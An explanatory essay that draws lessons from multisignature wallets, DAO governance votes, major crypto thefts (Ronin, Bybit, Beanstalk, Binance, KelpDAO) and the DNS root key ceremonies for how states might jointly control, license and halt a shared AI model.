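A secret ballot cannot unlock a model by itself. If only the states that voted yes supply their key shares afterward, they reveal their votes to one another. If the treaty requires every state to supply its share after a successful vote, a state that voted no can break the treaty by refusing. The trustees could hold the model's key instead, but then enough of them together could unlock the model without any vote. Secret ballots are therefore better suited to elections, such as choosing the judges who hold the tracing key, than to releasing a model.

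## What have jointly controlled blockchain wallets and organisations shown?

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep consistent by applying the same rules. People have used blockchains to put large sums of money under joint control, and thieves have attacked these arrangements.

A multisignature wallet is a program on such a ledger. It holds assets, stores its owners' public keys and pays out once enough owners have signed the same transaction. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, gives votes to its token holders, usually in proportion to their holdings. Holders can cast their votes or delegate them. A proposal can contain program code, which the network runs if the proposal passes.

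Jointly controlled wallets and organisations are both versions of the verifier that checks separate approvals against a written rule. On a blockchain, every computer in the network checks the approvals, and the others ignore any computer that accepts a payment the rule forbids.

### One proposal from vote to execution

In April 2026 an attacker stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token backed by Ethereum's currency, ether (ETH). Some of the money reached Arbitrum, a cheaper network that records its results on Ethereum. Arbitrum's Security Council, a committee of twelve elected members, moved 30,766 ETH to a frozen address. According to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026), only Arbitrum's DAO could move the money again.

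On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, asked the DAO to release the ETH to compensate the theft's victims. They set out this timetable:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Discussion on a public forum | 1 week |
| Non-binding trial vote | 1 week |
| Wait before voting opens | 3 days |
| Binding vote | 14 days, or up to 16 if the quorum arrives late |
| Wait on Arbitrum | 8 days |
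| Confirmation of the result on Ethereum | At least 1 week |
| Wait on Ethereum | 3 days |

The stages take 49 days in total. The waits after the vote give users who dislike the result time to take their assets off Arbitrum. The network then runs the approved code, so no treasurer has to make the payment. Several participants thought 49 days was too long, because users affected by the theft could lose more money while they waited.

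Voters could inspect the code before it ran. One noted in the *[Constitutional] AIP* discussion that the code would transfer about 0.05 ETH less than the text promised. Another participant worked out that the difference, roughly a hundred dollars, would cover the transaction fee. The first voter still objected, because a court might not accept a transfer that differed from the approved text.

A lawyer for people with unpaid American judgments against North Korea had already served a restraining notice on the DAO, with the permission of a federal court in New York (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*). If North Korean hackers had owned the ETH, it could have gone towards those judgments. A reply in the *[Constitutional] AIP* discussion argued that thieves never own what they steal, so the ETH still belonged to the victims.

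Delegates nevertheless approved the release in the trial vote, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order*. The court then allowed a binding vote on sending the ETH to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, which agreed to keep obeying the notice. On 11 May, Aave Labs and colleagues amended the proposal to match, replacing the original plan to send the ETH to a wallet that needed signatures from three of four named organisations.

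The court had no key or vote, but it could change where the money would go because the companies and people involved had to obey the law. Some delegates asked for protection against lawsuits before voting. Officials who hold key shares for an AI treaty would face the same problem if a national court ordered or forbade them to sign. The treaty could give them legal immunity, as many treaties do for the staff of international organisations.

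### Several keys within one attacker's reach

Ronin, a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity, required signatures from five of nine validators (the computers that approve its transactions) to release assets from its bridge to Ethereum. On 23 March 2022, attackers used five keys to take 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million units of a dollar-backed currency, worth roughly $600 million in total.

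The company behind the game, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators, as Ronin's *Back to Building* explains. The attackers tricked one employee and worked their way through the company's systems to all four. The fifth validator belonged to a separate organisation, the Axie DAO, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the attackers could use it.

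The quota of five out of nine holders worked as written, but the holders were not independent, so a thief had to compromise only one company. A count of the kind used earlier to compare treaty rules would have put the number at five holders. The same could happen to a treaty if five states stored their shares with one cloud provider, or if a small state let an ally sign for it during a crisis and forgot to withdraw the permission.

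Sky Mavis noticed the theft only six days later, after a user could not withdraw funds. It then said it would require approval from eight of nine validators, according to Fortune (2022), and planned to add more validators. With a quota of eight, any two validators can block every payment, so Sky Mavis, with four, would have had a veto. Adding independent key holders addresses the weakness more directly.

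KelpDAO's bridge had an even weaker rule. Whale Alert's *KelpDAO $293M rsETH Exploit* (2026) reports that the bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm messages that tokens had been destroyed on another blockchain. It released 116,500 rsETH on Ethereum after a false message that the same amount had been destroyed. A second, independent verifier would at least have forced the attacker to deceive both.

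A large quota does not guarantee security either. Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, splits its signing key among 150 validators, replaces it every three days and needs 100 of them to sign. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that it still lost about $12 million in a transaction that carried a valid signature. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed, but it had not published the explanation. A fault in the software that all the validators run seems more likely than an attacker breaking into 100 separate computers, and a higher quota would not protect against such a fault.

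### Votes that people can borrow or buy

Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a currency meant to be worth one dollar, had an emergency rule that let holders of two-thirds of the votes carry out a proposal 24 hours after its submission, without the usual process. On 17 April 2022 an attacker reached two-thirds of the votes with a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. The lender needs no collateral, because the network cancels the transaction if the borrower fails to repay.

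The attacker had already submitted two proposals. After the 24 hours, the attacker borrowed enough to control two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposals, took the DAO's assets and repaid the loan. Halborn, a security company, puts the total loss at $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) values the users' other lost assets at $77 million.

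The rule itself failed here because the 24-hour delay came before the decisive votes existed, so nobody had a chance to react to them. Arbitrum avoids this by counting the tokens that voters had when voting opened and by waiting again after the vote. A treaty that ties votes to contributions should likewise set each state's voting weight as of a date before a proposal appears. Otherwise a state could make a large payment, win one vote on releasing a model and then leave.

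Fixing the date does not stop someone from buying votes and keeping them. In 2026 an attacker spent $20,200 on tokens of Neutron, a blockchain that had been winding down since June, and won a vote that gave the attacker control of two applications holding $9.5 million. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the attacker escaped with $1.8 million. Each dollar spent on votes bought control of about $470, because the tokens had lost their value while the applications still held their users' money.

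Low turnout makes such purchases easier. Late in 2026 Arbitrum's DAO voted on another release, this time of 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB, the DAO's own voting token. Its Security Council had frozen both after a theft from the exchange Binance. By 2 December holders of 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour, enough to pass the quorum of 150 million (CoinLab, *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum*, 2026). That was 1.6% of the 10 billion ARB that Arbitrum created at the start.

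The quorum for such proposals is half of the delegated tokens that can vote, with a minimum of 150 million and a maximum of 450 million, according to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). A quorum of 150 million therefore means that no more than 300 million tokens could vote. The frozen ARB alone came to half the quorum. If the thieves had kept it and moved it to a wallet that could vote, they would have been among the DAO's larger voters.

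Votes are concentrated as well as scarce. The analysis company Chainalysis looked at ten large DAOs in 2022 and found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer studied the DAOs Compound, Uniswap and ENS in the same year. They also found that a few addresses held most of the voting power, but the largest voters rarely overturned what the smaller ones wanted.

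Low turnout should matter less in a treaty body than in a DAO, because nine governments that own an AI model have a strong reason to attend. Their votes, unlike DAO tokens, also can't be bought on an exchange. But voting power is concentrated in both, and the DAO figures show how quickly a quota based on active voters can shrink when other voters lose interest.

### Signatures on the wrong transaction

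On 21 February 2025 the exchange Bybit lost about $1.46 billion from a multisignature wallet that needed three of six signatures. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) describes how three signers approved a transaction on a website run by their wallet supplier, Safe, after the attackers had substituted a different transaction from the one displayed. Their signatures were genuine, but the transaction they signed replaced part of the wallet's program and gave the attackers complete control.

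An early analysis, Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), attributed the theft to attacks on the signers' own devices. Investigators later traced it to Safe. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the attackers tricked a developer there and used his computer to steal temporary passwords for the company's cloud account. They took 401,347 ETH and other assets, according to Rivas, Santos and Sanz's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025).

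The signers did not know what they were approving, and requiring more signatures would probably not have helped. If all six had looked at the same website, they could all have approved the same false description. Each government that signs AI approvals should therefore decode the message with its own software, on a machine from a different supplier than the other governments use.

A stricter rule for changing the wallet's program might also have helped. The three signers thought they were approving a payment, but their transaction changed the program. If payments had needed three signatures and program changes all six, the network would have rejected it. This is a practical reason for the earlier requirement that changing a voting rule be at least as hard as taking any action the rule protects.

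In the largest theft on record, attackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance in October 2026. According to the company's account, which Greig (2026) summarises in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, they compromised an engineer's computer through a fake job interview, then used stolen staff credentials to send requests to the company's internal signing service. EconoTimes' *Binance Estimates $6.3 Billion Loss After Unauthorized Withdrawal Requests* (2026) reports that Binance found no sign that anyone had exposed its private keys.

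Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, explains how the attackers emptied the largest wallet. Since 2025, a signed note has been able to put an Ethereum wallet under the control of a program. The note must carry the wallet's next transaction number, which changed every few seconds because Binance was constantly paying customers from it. So the attackers had the service sign fifty notes with consecutive numbers, and the network accepted one. A few minutes later they moved about $2.53 billion in a single transaction.

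An AI treaty that renewed chip licences every few minutes would depend on machines that sign automatically, as Binance's wallets did, although those wallets were not jointly controlled by rival parties. An attacker who could send requests to enough of those machines could obtain signatures without stealing any key shares. The machines should therefore sign only one kind of message, a short renewal of the existing rules, and leave everything else to people.

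Binance also said it lost time working out how to revoke access during the attack. According to Donnelly, replacing the wallet's keys would not have been enough, because the note stays in force until the same key signs a second note cancelling it. Treaty members would have to prepare and rehearse such a cancellation before they issued the first licence.

These cases cannot show how often joint control fails, because the news covers large thefts but not wallets that work correctly for ten years.

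### Pausing, freezing and shutting down

Many blockchain organisations let a small group stop things that only a larger group can start. Compound, a lending service, has a "pause guardian" that can switch off new loans and some other functions. It cannot switch them back on, nor can it stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing deposits. Beanstalk's development team also paused its system and turned off voting, but only after the money had been stolen.

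In 2019 MakerDAO, which issues the dollar-linked currency Dai, introduced an emergency shutdown that would freeze the system and let users claim the assets backing their Dai. At the time, holders of its voting tokens could trigger the shutdown by giving up 50,000 of them, about 5% of the total. Contributors lost their tokens unless voters later decided to replace them, so a small group could stop the whole system but had a strong reason not to do so lightly. States could adapt this by making those that halt a model pay part of the others' costs if an inquiry found no danger.

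Arbitrum's Security Council has more power than a pause guardian. To freeze the KelpDAO money, it replaced a contract on Ethereum with a version that could send transactions in another user's name. It then sent the stolen ETH to the frozen address as if the thief had ordered the transfer, and restored the old contract. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) announced these steps and drew thanks and criticism. One commenter, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that nine of the twelve members could use the same method on any address. Others asked for written rules on when the council may act, who may request it and what it must disclose afterwards.

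The council used the method again on 30 October, on the assets stolen from Binance. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) reports that this second freeze, of about $30 million, renewed the argument over the council's powers. The DAO still decides what happens to the money, so releasing it remains slower than freezing it. Voting on the Binance release was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. CoinLab also mentions an injunction issued by a court in Abu Dhabi on 18 November, and Binance had promised not to proceed while a court order prevented it.

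The criticism matters for AI because the council stops things by using a general power to rewrite the system. Nine members can use that power to stop a thief, but they can also use it to do serious harm. A stop key for an AI model should not grant such a power. Under that key, the device should accept a stop order and reject every other message, including new software.

In a proof-of-stake network, validators deposit tokens, and a block of transactions becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have signed it. Validators with more than a third can therefore stop blocks from becoming final by not signing. A blocking set of treaty members works by the same arithmetic. On 11 and 12 May 2023, Ethereum stopped finalising blocks without anyone deciding to stop it, because software faults had taken too many validators offline. The first stoppage lasted about 25 minutes and the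 second more than an hour.

Ethereum can also recover from a longer stall by gradually reducing the deposits of absent validators until those still present have two-thirds of what remains. No fixed set of key shares can do that, because the weights depend on who has been absent. This would be risky for an AI treaty, because an attacker who cut off three of nine states for long enough could let the other six decide alone.

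Validators have also stopped networks on purpose. After the Neutron attack, they halted Cosmos Hub, a blockchain connected to Neutron, for about 24 hours. During the halt, they moved 1.73 million of its tokens from the attacker's wallet to a multisignature wallet held by a group of validator companies, according to White. In May 2025, thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network. Sui's validators froze about $160 million of it by refusing to process transactions from the thieves' addresses. Software approved by a vote then returned the frozen money without the thieves' signatures.

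Most victims welcomed these decisions, while critics objected that validators who can block a thief can block anyone. In both cases, once enough validators had agreed to stop, the same companies could also agree on new software and move the money. Treaty members should expect the same pressure to go further after halting a model, as those who stopped it may also want to decide who gets it next.

### The keys to the internet's root zone

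The internet's root zone is under an older system of joint control, with no tokens and little money at stake. The root zone is the master list of top-level domains, such as .org and .fr. ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates it and uses a signing key so that computers can detect a forged list. Hardware security modules hold the key at two sites, in Virginia and California.

Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, drawn from many countries. They keep the physical keys to boxes that contain smartcards, and any three of them can activate the module. Seven other volunteers hold pieces of the key to the encrypted backups, and any five can recover that key. About four times a year, volunteers and staff meet at one of the sites, follow a published script and produce the signatures for the next three months. ICANN streams the ceremony and keeps a public record.

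The system's problems have been mundane. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and the ceremony was delayed four days while a locksmith drilled out the lock. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling. Some of them sent their keys to ICANN, whose staff used them while the volunteers watched remotely. The staff produced enough signatures to cover nine months instead of the usual three.

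That was a sensible response to an emergency, but it weakened two safeguards. Staff of one organisation temporarily held the keys of people meant to check on them, and because the signatures lasted longer, there were fewer chances to refuse. Members of an AI treaty that relied on expiring licences would face the same temptation in a war or an epidemic. The treaty could specify in advance who may stand in for an absent keyholder and how long members may extend a licence.

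The ceremonies also show that having keyholders from many countries does not make a system fully international. Both sites are in the United States, and the smartcards and the modules that contain the signing key stay there. If the US government seized both sites, the volunteers could not use the key anywhere else. States that jointly own a model would want secure sites in several member states, each able to work without the others.

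### Ledgers, weights and chips

Validators can enforce decisions about a blockchain asset because the asset is an entry in the ledger. If they refuse to change the entry, the owner cannot spend the asset, wherever the owner is. Model weights, by contrast, are a file that works on any suitable computer, so no group of validators can move a stolen copy to a frozen address.

Even on blockchains, freezing recovered only part of the stolen assets. Arbitrum's council secured about a quarter of the KelpDAO loss. Binance and other companies froze about 45% of the $6.34 billion, and Donnelly estimates that the attackers still held $3.33 billion in assets that nobody could freeze. Almost nothing could be recovered if model weights were stolen, so an emergency council that acted within hours would be too late. Delays before a release matter more for a model than for money, because they are the last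 chance to object.

Licensed chips are more like a blockchain ledger, because if a chip really cannot run without a fresh licence, members can stop it after someone has stolen it, much as validators can refuse a thief's transactions. But thousands of computers check each transaction on a large blockchain, whereas each chip would check its own licence, in a building that its owner controls. An owner who defeated that check could run the chip without any other computer having to approve it.

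The thefts are a better guide to joint control of AI than the recoveries. American authorities blame North Korea for the attacks on Ronin and Binance, and state hackers of that kind would have strong reasons to target a powerful AI model. The attackers reached the keys or signing systems through an employee, and at Ronin also through a forgotten permission, without breaking the mathematics of signatures. A treaty could copy the blockchains' quotas exactly and still be open to the same attacks.

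Members who lose a dispute on a blockchain can also keep running their own version of the ledger, an option that treaty members should not want. In 2016, after a thief drained a fund called The DAO, most of Ethereum's users adopted software that reversed the theft. A minority refused and kept the original ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic. Each ledger had its own currency, with its own market price. If the owners of an AI model split in the same way and both sides had the weights, there would be two working models, and no coalition could stop both.
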